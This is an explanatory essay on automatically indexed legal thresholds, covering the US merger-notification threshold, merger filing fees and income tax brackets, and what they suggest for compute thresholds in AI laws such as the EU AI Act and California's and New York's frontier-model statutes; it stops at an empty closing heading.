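# Automatically indexed thresholds in merger review and tax law, and what they suggest for AI thresholds

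## What is an indexed legal threshold, and what would one do for AI?

An indexed threshold is a legal cutoff that changes by a formula tied to an outside measurement, without a new vote or policy decision. Laws use cutoffs to set who has a duty and who is exempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives two US examples: banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping rules. A fixed cutoff stays the same until somebody changes it, even as prices rise and the economy grows. Indexing is one way to adjust it for those changes. The United States indexes income tax brackets and the size at which companies must report a merger. Some writers on AI policy have proposed something similar for laws that apply to AI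 models based on the amount of computation used to train them.

The merger notification threshold began as a fixed dollar amount, which became outdated. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies to tell the government about large mergers before closing them, and then to wait, usually for 30 days. Congress set the minimum size of a notifiable deal at $15 million and left it there until February 2001. Howell, in *Why premerger review needed reform, and still does*, recalls that the Act's advocates had expected about 150 notifications a year. The Federal Trade Commission (2000) counted 1,529 in fiscal year 1991, and the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice (2002), the two agencies that receive the notifications, counted 4,926 in fiscal year 2000.

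Inflation does not explain all of that growth, because the merger wave of the late 1990s would have produced many filings under almost any cutoff. But the old threshold did capture many small deals. Hatch (2000), in *S. 1854, the 21st Century Acquisition Reform and Improvements Act of 2000*, told the Senate that deals too small to meet the proposed $50 million threshold made up over half of those reported in 1999. Hatch sponsored the bill and had good reason to press the point, but the complaint that nobody had adjusted the thresholds since 1976, "even for inflation", was true.

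### Four ways to update a legal number

A legislature can pass a new statute, which can change anything, including what the law measures. But this can take decades, as it did for the merger test, and nothing obliges a legislature to revisit a threshold that is becoming outdated.

It can also hand the decision to an agency. Officials can move faster than legislators and consider facts that no formula covers. But because they have discretion, regulated companies will lobby over each change, and the agency may decide to do nothing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States which found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so, such as "at least every X years".

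Under a fixed schedule, the statute lists the threshold's current and future values, such as $50 million now and $55 million in three years. Nobody has to decide anything later, so there is no delay or discretion. But the legislature has to predict what values will be appropriate, and if it is wrong, the threshold will still change on schedule to the wrong value.

An index replaces the guess with a measurement. The remaining delay is the time it takes to collect and publish the statistic. An index also reduces discretion, although some moves to the people who draft the formula and the statisticians who compile the index. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need a way to revise or replace the metric behind an AI threshold as well as its value. An index updates only the value, so it can't correct a law that measures the wrong thing, which is a limit that matters for a young technology.

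### The parts of an indexed threshold

The merger threshold makes a good specimen, because the U.S. Code packs most of the parts into one sentence. The *base amount*, the starting number that the formula multiplies, is $50 million, which Congress substituted for the old $15 million in amendments of 2000. The *index*, the outside measurement that the threshold follows, is gross national product. The *reference period* is the year ending September 30, 2003, the fixed point for every later comparison. The *formula* applies the percentage change in the index since then, which comes to this:

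**new threshold = base amount × (index now ÷ index in the base year)**

The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) shows the result for one year. The notice does not print the ratio, but it adjusts an original $1 billion to $2.678 billion, so gross national product had grown to about 2.678 times its base-year level. Multiplying $50 million by that ratio gives $133.9 million, the notifiable size for 2026.

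*Rounding* is mostly a clerical matter. The notice gives the threshold to the nearest $100,000. An earlier draft of the reform, printed in the Congressional Record (2000), would have rounded to the nearest $1 million. The 2026 threshold would then be $134 million, and a deal worth $133.95 million would fall below it instead of above it. Rounding matters more when a formula multiplies last year's rounded figure, because the errors can accumulate. The merger formula avoids this by starting from the original $50 million every year.

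*Publication* and the *effective date* determine when the new number binds people. The agency has to publish the adjusted amount before it changes anyone's duties, because the statute refers to amounts "as so adjusted and published". The Commission published its 2026 figures on January 16 and they took effect on February 17, giving companies about a month's warning.

The last part is the *fallback rule*, which specifies what to do if the index is late, missing or discontinued. The notification section of the Code has no fallback rule for gross national product. It also doesn't define the term or specify a *vintage*, meaning the version of a statistic published at a given date, before later revisions. A separate rule, which adjusts merger filing fees, does provide for a successor. It refers to the Consumer Price Index as determined by the Department of Labor "or its successor". That wording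 would cover a government reorganization, but not a month for which no prices were collected.

Small differences in wording also determine which way an indexed number can move. The merger thresholds follow the percentage *change* in gross national product, so a shrinking economy could lower them, but the filing fees follow the percentage *increase*, "if any", in consumer prices, so falling prices cannot push them below their starting level.

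### Three official indexes

Gross national product (GNP) is the money value of the output that a country's residents produce in a year. The US Department of Commerce compiles it and revises its estimates as better data come in. GNP rises when prices rise and when the country produces more. Hatch described the merger bill as indexing the threshold "for inflation", but a GNP index also adjusts for growth in output. It keeps the threshold roughly constant as a share of the economy, whereas a price index keeps the threshold's purchasing power constant.

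The Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U) tracks the prices that people in towns and cities pay for a representative basket of goods and services. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it monthly. Government bodies use it to adjust the federal poverty guidelines, food assistance and the income tax brackets of several states (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025).

The chained CPI (C-CPI-U) covers the same population but accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. If beef becomes expensive and people buy more chicken, their cost of living rises by less than the cost of the old basket, so the chained index tends to grow more slowly. The Bureau revises it after first publication because data on what people bought arrive late. Federal income tax brackets follow this index.

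The choice of index can matter more than any other part of the formula. For merger filing fees, the law adjusts the size bands by GNP and the fees by consumer prices, both from the year ending September 2022. By the Federal Trade Commission's 2026 notice, the threshold for the top band had risen about 17 percent, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion, while the fee for that band had risen about 9 percent, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million.

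### Compute thresholds in AI law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's operations per second to the speedometer reading. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. The figure 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP would take roughly five times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

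A compute threshold is a legal cutoff that applies duties, such as safety testing or incident reporting, to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The reasoning is that models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors and do more, so training compute is a rough proxy for how much harm a model could cause. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator may be able to check it against the records of the company that rented out the chips. But a small model specialized in biology may be dangerous with a fraction of the compute, and Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute, if at all, as an easily applied first filter. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) adds that the main threshold regimes ignore the compute a model uses to answer questions after training, although developers can now make models much more capable at that stage.

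There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Many published estimates cover only the final run of the main training phase. Under the EU's law, the count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of artificial training data. The same model can therefore have two different totals. This is awkward for any threshold and worse for an indexed one, because the formula works only if compute is counted the same way in the law and the index.

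Late in 2026 the position in the main jurisdictions is as follows.

| Law | Compute number | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 1, 2026 | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
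| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in the original text of December 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The legislature, which has already amended the Act once |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce, while it lasted |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the AI Act gives it, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states that September.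 The following spring, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months. Ansari's survey of September 2026 lists the threshold at its original value. Delegating the power removed the need for a new statute, but the Commission still had to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold and by how much.

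California's Act became law in September 2025 and, according to Alston & Bird, took effect at the start of 2026. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the Act's definitions each year, but only the legislature can enact them. New York has already amended its Act by statute. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, the original Act applied to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It also included a test based on a developer's spending on compute, and the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes an agreement to replace that test with one of $500 million in revenue. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version brings some key definitions closer to California's and gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the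 state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments took three months from the signing of the first version, which is very quick for a statutory change. It helped that the governor and legislative leaders had settled the terms before that signing.

None of these compute thresholds is indexed. The EU Act comes closest, since it says its threshold should change over time to reflect developments such as better algorithms, but it gives no formula. Fixed compute thresholds quickly become outdated. Two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

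That article discusses a proposal called "effective compute", which would work like an index. A law would state its limit in the compute of a particular year, for instance 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, much as an economist states a price in 2023 dollars. The outside measurement would be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If better methods let developers match a 2023 model with half the compute, the ratio in the formula would be one half and the limit would drop to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No official body publishes such a ratio, and the article points out that there is no agreed way to calculate one, or even an agreed test of performance. The ratio also would not account for new safeguards, which might justify a higher limit. An index based on the largest training runs would raise the limit instead, and people disagree on whether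 an AI threshold should fall as methods improve or rise with the largest models.

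## How does the US merger-notification threshold adjust itself, and has it caught the right deals?

Congress first used the formula on a different antitrust rule. The Clayton Act of 1914, which now contains the merger-notification rules, also bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The *Antitrust Amendments Act of 1990* limited that ban to corporations that each had more than $10 million in capital, surplus and undivided profits, and exempted them if either company's competing sales were less than $1 million. Both amounts "shall be increased (or decreased)" each October 1 by the percentage change in gross national product since the year ending September 30, 1989, as determined by the Department of Commerce "or its successor".

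The merger amendments of 2000 refer to this 1990 clause instead of repeating it. The U.S. Code requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to adjust the merger thresholds "in the same manner", which fills two gaps in the merger section. First, the merger section does not name the agency whose GNP figure counts. The 1990 clause does, and its provision for a successor presumably also applies. Second, the merger section calls for the change in GNP "for such fiscal year", which taken alone would mean a year that has just begun when the new thresholds appear. The 1990 clause refers to "the year then ended", and the FTC follows that reading. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds to Decrease for First Time Based Upon Annual Indexing* (2010) explains that the thresholds the FTC published in January 2010 reflected the fiscal year that had ended the previous September.

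The adjustment applies to several amounts at once. In unadjusted terms, a deal worth more than $200 million requires notification whatever the size of the companies. A deal worth between $50 million and $200 million generally requires it only if one company has at least $100 million in sales or assets and the other at least $10 million, which lawyers call the size-of-person test. For 2026, the $50 million and $200 million deal values are adjusted to $133.9 million and $535.5 million, and the $100 million and $10 million company sizes to $267.8 million and $26.8 million.

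### Three drafts of one clause

Hatch's bill started with a threshold of $35 million, which the Judiciary Committee raised to $50 million. The Congressional Record for October 19, 2000 prints both the committee's text and the substitute that the Senate passed that day. Congress enacted a third version in December as part of a larger appropriations act.

| Version | First adjustment | Frequency | Base year, ending September 30 |
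|---|---|---|---|
| Committee bill | January 2005 | Every year | None stated |
| Senate substitute | Fiscal year 2003 | Every third year | 2001 |
| Enacted law | Fiscal year 2005 | Every year | 2003 |

The committee's version had a serious flaw. It required the FTC to adjust the $50 million threshold using the method in the 1990 clause but set no base year, and the only base year in the 1990 clause is 1989. Under a literal reading, the first adjustment would have added fifteen years of growth to a number Congress chose in 2000.

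The size of that error can be calculated from two notices that the FTC published on the same day in 2026. *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) raises the $10 million threshold for interlocking directorates to $54,402,000, a multiplier of 5.4402 since 1989. The merger multiplier, which runs from 2003, is about 2.677. Dividing the first by the second shows that GNP roughly doubled between the two base years. The committee's threshold would therefore have passed $100 million at its first adjustment and would now be about $272 million. The FTC might have found a more sensible reading, but the later drafts removed the problem by stating a base year.

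The Senate substitute would have adjusted the threshold every three years. Leahy (2000) told the Senate in *Passage of S. 1854* that the antitrust agencies supported the threshold changes. Less frequent adjustments give companies fewer new numbers to learn, but each adjustment is larger. If GNP grew by 5 percent a year, the threshold would rise by almost 16 percent every third year, and a company with a deal slightly above the threshold would have a good reason to wait for the next increase.

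The enacted law returned to annual adjustment, but the $50 million threshold took effect on February 1, 2001 and stayed fixed for four years. Because the base year ended in September 2003, the formula also left out economic growth between the reform and the base year, so the threshold fell slightly relative to the economy before indexing began.

### How the FTC put the index to work

Indexing would have made the many dollar amounts in the FTC's rules and worked examples out of date every January. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005) solved this by adding "(as adjusted)" after each amount that moves. A definition of that phrase refers readers to a table the FTC publishes each January. The rule text still reads "$50 million (as adjusted)".

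Congress required the FTC to adjust only some of these amounts, and the FTC indexed several others by choice. One rule exempts certain purchases of foreign companies and uses limits of $50 million and $110 million. If those limits had stayed fixed while the economy grew, the exemption would have covered fewer deals over time, so the FTC adjusts them in step with the main thresholds. Another rule sets the points at which a buyer who already holds shares in a company must file again before buying more. Those points had to match the filing-fee bands, or companies would have faced two sets of numbers.

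The FTC also had to protect buyers who were partway through a purchase. A buyer files for a particular notification threshold and then has a year to reach it. Suppose a buyer filed in late 2021 to acquire more than $92 million of a company's shares, and the threshold rose to $101 million before the buyer reached it. Under the 2005 rule, reaching $92 million within the year is enough. For five years after the waiting period, the buyer can keep buying up to the next threshold, as adjusted.

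Adjusted amounts round up to the next $100,000. Rounding up always favors the companies, though never by more than $100,000.

The FTC adopted all this without inviting public comment, reasoning that the amendments were technical and merely carried out what the statute required. FTC staff calculated that 45 of the 1,104 transactions reported in fiscal year 2003 would not have had to be reported if the thresholds had risen by GNP's average annual growth over the previous fifteen years. At two filings per transaction and 39 hours per filing, that would have saved companies 3,510 hours of work, about 4 percent of the total. One year of indexing is a small change, which probably helps explain why it attracts so little attention.

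### Checking the 2026 numbers

The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 table has enough rows to estimate the multiplier closely. Each published amount is the original amount times the multiplier, rounded up to the next $100,000. The $50 million row shows $133.9 million, so the unrounded result was more than $133.8 million and no more than $133.9 million. Dividing those bounds by $50 million gives a range for the multiplier, and other rows narrow it.

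| Original amount | 2026 amount | Multiplier is more than | and at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $133.9 million | 2.6760 | 2.6780 |
| $110 million | $294.5 million | 2.6764 | 2.6773 |
| $200 million | $535.5 million | 2.6770 | 2.6775 |

Only a multiplier between 2.6770 and 2.6773 satisfies all three rows. The table's figure for an original $1 billion, $2.678 billion, also fits, because the FTC rounded it up to the next million. If the FTC had rounded to the nearest $100,000, the multiplier would be slightly higher, but still below 2.678. Readers can therefore confirm from the table that the FTC applied one ratio throughout. Checking the ratio itself requires two Commerce Department figures, GNP for the year ending September 2025 and for the base year, and the choice of data release could affect the last digits.

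If the $50 million threshold had been indexed to consumer prices, it would be about $88 million, some $46 million below the actual threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' CPI-U rose about 75 percent, from 185.2 in September 2003 to 324.8 in September 2025. A $100 million deal, which does not require notification now, would require it under a price index. The gap between the two thresholds comes from growth in real output, and it will widen for as long as the economy grows. Hatch told the Senate that indexing would stop an expanding economy from outgrowing the threshold, and only an index like GNP does that.

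### When the economy shrank

The words "or decreased" have applied twice. In January 2010 the FTC lowered the threshold from $65.2 million to $63.4 million after GNP fell in the recession. In 2021 it fell again, from $94 million to $92 million, which Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Thresholds Adjust Downward for Just Second Time Ever* (2021) attributes to the economic decline of 2020. The other amounts fell proportionally. WilmerHale's *HSR Size of Transaction Threshold to Decrease to $92 Million* (2021) shows the amount originally set at $100 million falling from $188 million to $184 million.

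A lower threshold brings more deals under the law. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010) told clients to expect this but noted that the difference was not dramatic. The change could still affect companies that had already agreed on a deal, because new thresholds apply to any transaction that closes on or after the effective date. Two companies that agreed on a $64 million sale in January 2010 did not have to file a notification if they closed at once, but they did if they closed in March and met the size-of-person test.

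The threshold also lags behind the economy. The lower figure for 2021 took effect that March, when the economy was already recovering. The next adjustment raised the threshold by almost 10 percent, from $92 million to $101 million, according to the FTC. The delay does little harm for merger notices, because nobody has to undo anything and few deals are near the threshold.

### One index for the fee bands, another for the fees

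Companies pay a fee when they notify a merger, and the fee depends on the size of the deal. Since 2022, when Congress rewrote the fee schedule, the U.S. Code has indexed the size bands to GNP but the fees to consumer prices.

Because the bands rise faster than the fees, a deal of a fixed size can fall into a cheaper band over time. Under the original schedule, a $180 million deal fell in the second band and cost $100,000 to notify. By 2026 the bottom band extended to $189.6 million, and the same deal cost $35,000. The slower growth in fees also affects the agencies' income. Foer (2000), in *Statement of Albert A. Foer*, told a Senate subcommittee that filing fees would pay for the whole federal antitrust budget that year. If fees keep pace only with prices, the income from a typical filing shrinks relative to the economy whose mergers the agencies review.

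The fee clause has more safeguards than the merger clause, but they are weaker than they look. Fees round to the nearest $5,000, which pushed the lowest one up from $30,000 to $35,000, or 17 percent, when prices had risen by about 9 percent. The FTC must leave the fees alone if prices have risen by less than 1 percent since 2022, but they have already risen far more than that, so this rule will probably never apply again. The fees also follow only the increase in prices, "if any". Those words keep the fees from falling below their 2022 level, but a fee that had risen 9 percent since then could still drop back to 8 percent above that level. The same wording would not have stopped the merger thresholds from falling in 2010 and 2021, because GNP was still far above its 2003 level. A law meant never to lower a threshold has to compare each year with the one before.

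### What happened when the base amount jumped

The formula has worked as Congress designed it to, but whether the threshold catches the right deals depends more on the base amount. Economists could study the effect of changing the base because the 2001 reform raised the threshold overnight from $15 million to $50 million and left the rules on which mergers are illegal unchanged.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared two groups of deals from 1994 to 2011: those large enough to require notification before 2001 but not afterward, and those large enough throughout. Within each group, Wollmann separated mergers between companies in the same industry from all other mergers. The reform made every small deal cheaper and quicker, but only companies buying a competitor had much to fear from an antitrust review. If the prospect of review had been discouraging harmful deals, small mergers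 between competitors should have risen after 2001 and other small mergers should not.

Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the newly exempt deals, and investigations of such deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. The acquired companies had average revenue of about $15 million, so over ten years the extra mergers covered roughly $50 billion of output. The estimate barely changed when Wollmann excluded either deals above $150 million, which might be a poor comparison for small ones, or software companies, which made up about a tenth of the newly exempt mergers between competitors.

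These effects are far larger than those of indexing. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* reports that the jump in the base amount cut notifications by 70 percent, while FTC staff expected a year of GNP growth to cut them by 4 percent. Indexing to GNP has since kept the threshold at the same level relative to the economy, whereas a fixed $50 million threshold would have slowly recaptured some of the exempted deals as prices rose.

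Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the reform increased merger activity but disputes that this did any harm. One objection is that Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are very broad. For example, a funeral home in Ohio and one in Oregon share a code but do not compete. Stapp cites a comparison with 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s, in which the coded industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market in 52 cases.

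This is a fair objection to any claim about prices, but it weakens the finding about deterrence less. Counting many non-competitors as competitors should make the difference between the two kinds of merger look smaller, yet Wollmann still found a large one. Stapp also suggests that companies may have bought more small targets simply because the regulatory cost had fallen. But that cost fell for all small deals, and the rise came almost entirely from deals within an industry.

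Stapp's argument about costs and benefits is stronger. The agencies blocked about 13 mergers a year before the reform and 9 a year after it, too few to show whether enforcement suffered. Wollmann concedes that his paper cannot show whether the extra mergers did more harm than good, and that a higher threshold might free the agencies to pursue more important cases.

Wollmann's later study, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers part of this for the dialysis industry. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a local market may contain only two clinics. Because Medicare mostly sets the prices, clinics compete on quality. The study followed about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which required notification. The FTC forced the buyer to sell clinics in nearly 90 percent of the notified acquisitions that would have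 created highly concentrated local markets, but almost never in the exempt ones, even when the deal created a monopoly.

Patients did worse after exempt acquisitions that greatly increased local concentration. Survival fell by 2 percentage points from 86 percent, and the share of patients who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger in the period would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in agency costs. The cost figure leaves out what companies would have spent on filing, and the benefit figure depends on a model of how many deals the FTC would have stopped. Even with large errors in both figures, the benefits would exceed the costs. Dialysis is an extreme case, with tiny markets and very sick patients, and the ratio of benefits to costs would be lower in most industries. But the study measures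 harm in actual local markets, and Stapp had found no such evidence in the earlier work.

### Deals just below the line

A threshold also gives companies a reason to keep deals below it. The HSR rules forbid structuring a deal to avoid notification. Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any such device and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. A company that fails to file when required faces a civil penalty for each day of violation. The penalty amount is usually adjusted for inflation, but it was not in 2026.

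Companies seem to keep deals just below the threshold anyway. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined US deals from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40 percent more than expected just below the thresholds that trigger review. The annual adjustment gave them an unusually good test, because if sellers simply liked a particular price, the cluster of deals would stay at that price. In a 2021 summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, also under that title, the same researchers report that the cluster moves each year with the threshold. They found no cluster below the following year's threshold, and none among hotel and real estate deals, which never require notification.

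Buyers may use other contract terms to keep the official price below the threshold. Deals just under it more often include earnouts, which are payments that depend on how the business performs after the sale. The buyer has to estimate what an earnout is worth, so it can choose an estimate that keeps the total under the threshold. Buyers in these deals also more often keep the target's chief executive, extend its directors' insurance, and agree to bear more of the loss if the seller's promises turn out to be untrue, all of which can compensate the seller for a lower official price. After such deals, competitors' share prices rose, and in retail so did the prices of products that the merged company and its rivals both sold. Competitors would not normally gain from a merger that only made one firm more efficient.

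Wollmann had earlier doubted that this kind of evidence was available, for two reasons. First, parties like round prices, and the 2001 threshold was a round number. The appendix lists 293 deals at exactly $50 million and 10 or fewer in each of the narrow price bands on either side. Second, Wollmann argued that the ban on manipulation, with its heavy penalties, would deter most companies. Indexing largely removed the first problem, because few people naturally prefer to sell a company for $63.4 million. The cluster is evidence that the ban does not deter everyone, although it doesn't prove that any particular deal broke the rule. If a seller really accepted a lower price, the FTC would have to show why.

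Like Wollmann's first paper, the clustering studies can only use deals with a published price. Almost 60 percent of the deals in Wollmann's later sample had none. Wollmann inferred prices for some of them from the total that each public buyer reported spending on acquisitions in a year. If a company spent $40 million and made one acquisition, the price was $40 million. Most of the inferred prices fell between $10 million and $100 million, so the deals would have required notification under the original thresholds but not under the new ones. Mergers between competitors also increased among these deals after 2001. Including them raised the estimated output affected by exempt mergers between competitors from $273 billion to $658 billion.

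Most of the deals that escape review are well below the threshold, so their owners did not need to structure them to avoid it. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) examines purchases of publicly traded companies, whose prices are hard to manipulate. It finds that unreported deals still led to less research spending, fewer patents and more concentrated industries than reported ones. Stricter enforcement of the avoidance rule would not catch these deals.

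Other deals avoid notification because of how they are structured. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia about its arrangement with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia had taken a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and agreed to hire its key employees, but had not bought its shares or assets. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that the companies apparently did not file, and that the senators suggested they had broken the avoidance rule. If the law does not count a license and job offers as an acquisition, such a deal escapes notification whatever its price and wherever the threshold is set.

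### What the index preserves

Foer, who led the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group for stronger enforcement, predicted much of this in February 2000. Foer told the senators that raising the thresholds once and indexing them would be reasonable if the original thresholds were correct in some sense, but that they had been arbitrary in 1976 and still were. Foer estimated that the bill's original threshold of $35 million, which Congress later raised to $50 million, would eliminate about 1,700 notifications a year, including seven or eight for mergers that the agencies would otherwise have stopped or modified. Foer expected greater harm later, as lawyers advised clients that small mergers with competitors, previously unthinkable, now carried little risk.

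Under the old law, the threshold kept pace with the economy only if Congress voted to change it. The formula solved that problem. A deal worth one part in 200,000 of national output is on the same side of the line in 2026 as it would have been in 2005. But consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2000, so the new $50 million threshold was close to the old $15 million adjusted for inflation. The reform mostly restored the 1976 judgment about how large a deal must be to require notification, and each January's adjustment preserves that judgment, whether or not it was right.

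No plausible base amount would work for some markets, such as dialysis. A single clinic may be worth $3 million to $5 million, so buying the only rival in town would have been exempt at a threshold of $15 million, $50 million or $133.9 million. The law uses the deal's absolute size, but the harm depends on its size relative to the market.

The size-of-person test has a similar defect, and indexing probably makes it worse. The test counts the assets in a company's accounts, but US accounting rules leave out nearly all the patents, software and brands that a company has developed itself. In *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) used the values that buyers assign to these assets after a purchase to estimate that counting them would require notification of about 263 more deals a year, over half of them between competitors. Among drug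 companies, buyers in unreported deals were about 40 percent more likely than those in reported deals to drop the project they had acquired. Growth in software and new medicines raises GNP and therefore the asset threshold, but much of the value never appears in the accounts to which the threshold applies.

An FTC study of the five largest technology companies found 616 acquisitions worth at least $1 million between 2010 and 2019 that the companies did not have to report, according to the National Law Review. Wollmann notes that many would have required notification if the thresholds had counted other forms of payment, such as debt and deferred compensation.

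Every proposed remedy requires someone to make a new decision. Foer suggested keeping small deals in the system with a lower fee and a shorter form, and Wollmann has proposed much the same. The FTC tried to get more information from the companies that do file by introducing a longer form, but a federal court in Texas struck it down. Washington, California and Colorado have passed their own notification laws. Congress has left the base amount at $50 million.

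## How are income tax brackets indexed to inflation?

Income tax brackets use the same basic formula as the merger threshold, but the index measures prices instead of output. A bracket is a band of income with its own tax rate. A person's first dollars fall in the lowest band, and each higher rate applies only to the income inside its band. Until 1985, the dollar limits of the US brackets changed only when Congress voted to change them, so inflation could raise people's taxes without a vote, which economists call bracket creep.

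### How inflation raised taxes

According to McClelland's *Adjusting the Individual Income Tax for Inflation* (2023), the 30 percent bracket for a single taxpayer began at $15,000 in both January 1979 and December 1981, although consumer prices rose by more than 37 percent over that period.

A single taxpayer with a taxable income of $12,000 at the start of 1979 would have needed about $16,440 by the end of 1981 to keep pace with prices. The 30 percent bracket started at $15,000, so the last $1,440 of that income would have been taxed at 30 percent, even though the taxpayer could buy no more than before. If the bracket had moved with prices, it would have started at about $20,550, well above the taxpayer's income. It was also easier to move into a higher bracket then than it is now, because single taxpayers faced 26 brackets in 1978, compared with seven in 2022.

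Bracket creep affected a large part of the population. According to *Tax Indexing* (1983), about 3 percent of taxpayers faced a rate of 30 percent or more on their last dollar of income in 1960, and 34 percent did by 1981. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published the paper in support of indexing. *Tax Indexing* attributes the whole increase to bracket creep, but real incomes also grew over those two decades and would have carried many people into higher brackets without any inflation.

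Congress responded by cutting taxes every few years. According to Tax Notes, a tax journal, federal income tax receipts were 8.1 percent of gross domestic product in fiscal year 1960 and 9.2 percent in 1980, so the cuts roughly offset bracket creep in total. But they were a poor substitute for indexing, because they came irregularly and let legislators take credit for tax cuts that mostly reversed tax increases caused by inflation.

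The Senate Finance Committee (1978) estimated that an early indexing bill, sponsored by Senator Bob Dole, would cost $5 billion in its first year and $41 billion in its fifth. Such estimates make indexing look expensive because they count the revenue from future bracket creep as money the government already has.

### The 1981 Act and its four-year delay

The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 combined indexing with a large tax cut. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *General Explanation of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981* (1981) describes rate cuts that grew each year until they reached 23 percent in 1984. From January 1985, the brackets and the personal exemption (an amount taxpayers could subtract from their income for each family member) would follow the CPI-U.

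Indexing therefore began only after the last of the rate cuts. Until then, inflation could keep eroding the cuts, which made the package cheaper for the Treasury. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares budget estimates for Congress. Its *Distributional Implications of Repeal or Delay of Income Tax Indexation* (1983) reports that when the Act passed, forecasters expected inflation to take back $108 billion of the cuts over fiscal years 1983 and 1984. By early 1983 the estimate had fallen to $49 billion because inflation had slowed.

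Supporters of indexing argued mainly that people should not pay a larger share of their income in tax just because their pay had kept up with prices, and that a government whose revenue grew faster than the economy would be tempted to spend it. *Federal Income Tax Reform in 1985* (Tatom, 1985) quotes Representative Barber Conable, who considered indexing the most significant reform he had voted for in 20 years in Congress.

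Opponents mostly pointed to the deficit. CBO's memorandum includes estimates that repealing indexing before it started would raise $6 billion in fiscal year 1985 and $40 billion in 1988. Some people who liked indexing in principle wanted to postpone it, arguing that low inflation had made the rate cuts more generous than Congress intended.

The two sides could also disagree about who would gain. The Heritage Foundation called indexing a break for "the little guy". CBO projected 1988 tax bills for families of four whose incomes rose at exactly the same rate as prices from 1983.

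| Family income in 1983 | 1988 tax with indexing | 1988 tax without indexing | Increase in tax | Loss of after-tax income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $397 | $585 | 47.4% | 1.6% |
| $20,000 | $1,948 | $2,170 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| $50,000 | $9,062 | $10,174 | 12.3% | 2.1% |
| $100,000 | $27,614 | $29,843 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| $500,000 | $214,777 | $218,395 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Without indexing, the poorest of these families would have had by far the largest percentage increase in tax, and the richest would have paid the most extra dollars. Families with incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 would have lost the largest share of their after-tax income. Heritage's claim is therefore correct only when measured by the percentage increase in tax.

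The memorandum also shows that the effect of delaying indexing by a year would have depended on the base year. If Congress had moved only the starting date, the brackets would have caught up with all the inflation since 1983 as soon as indexing began. If it had also moved the base year, the brackets would never have adjusted for the skipped year of inflation, and the delay would still have brought in $12 billion in 1988, three years after it ended. Congress did neither, and indexing began on schedule.

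### The formula, step by step

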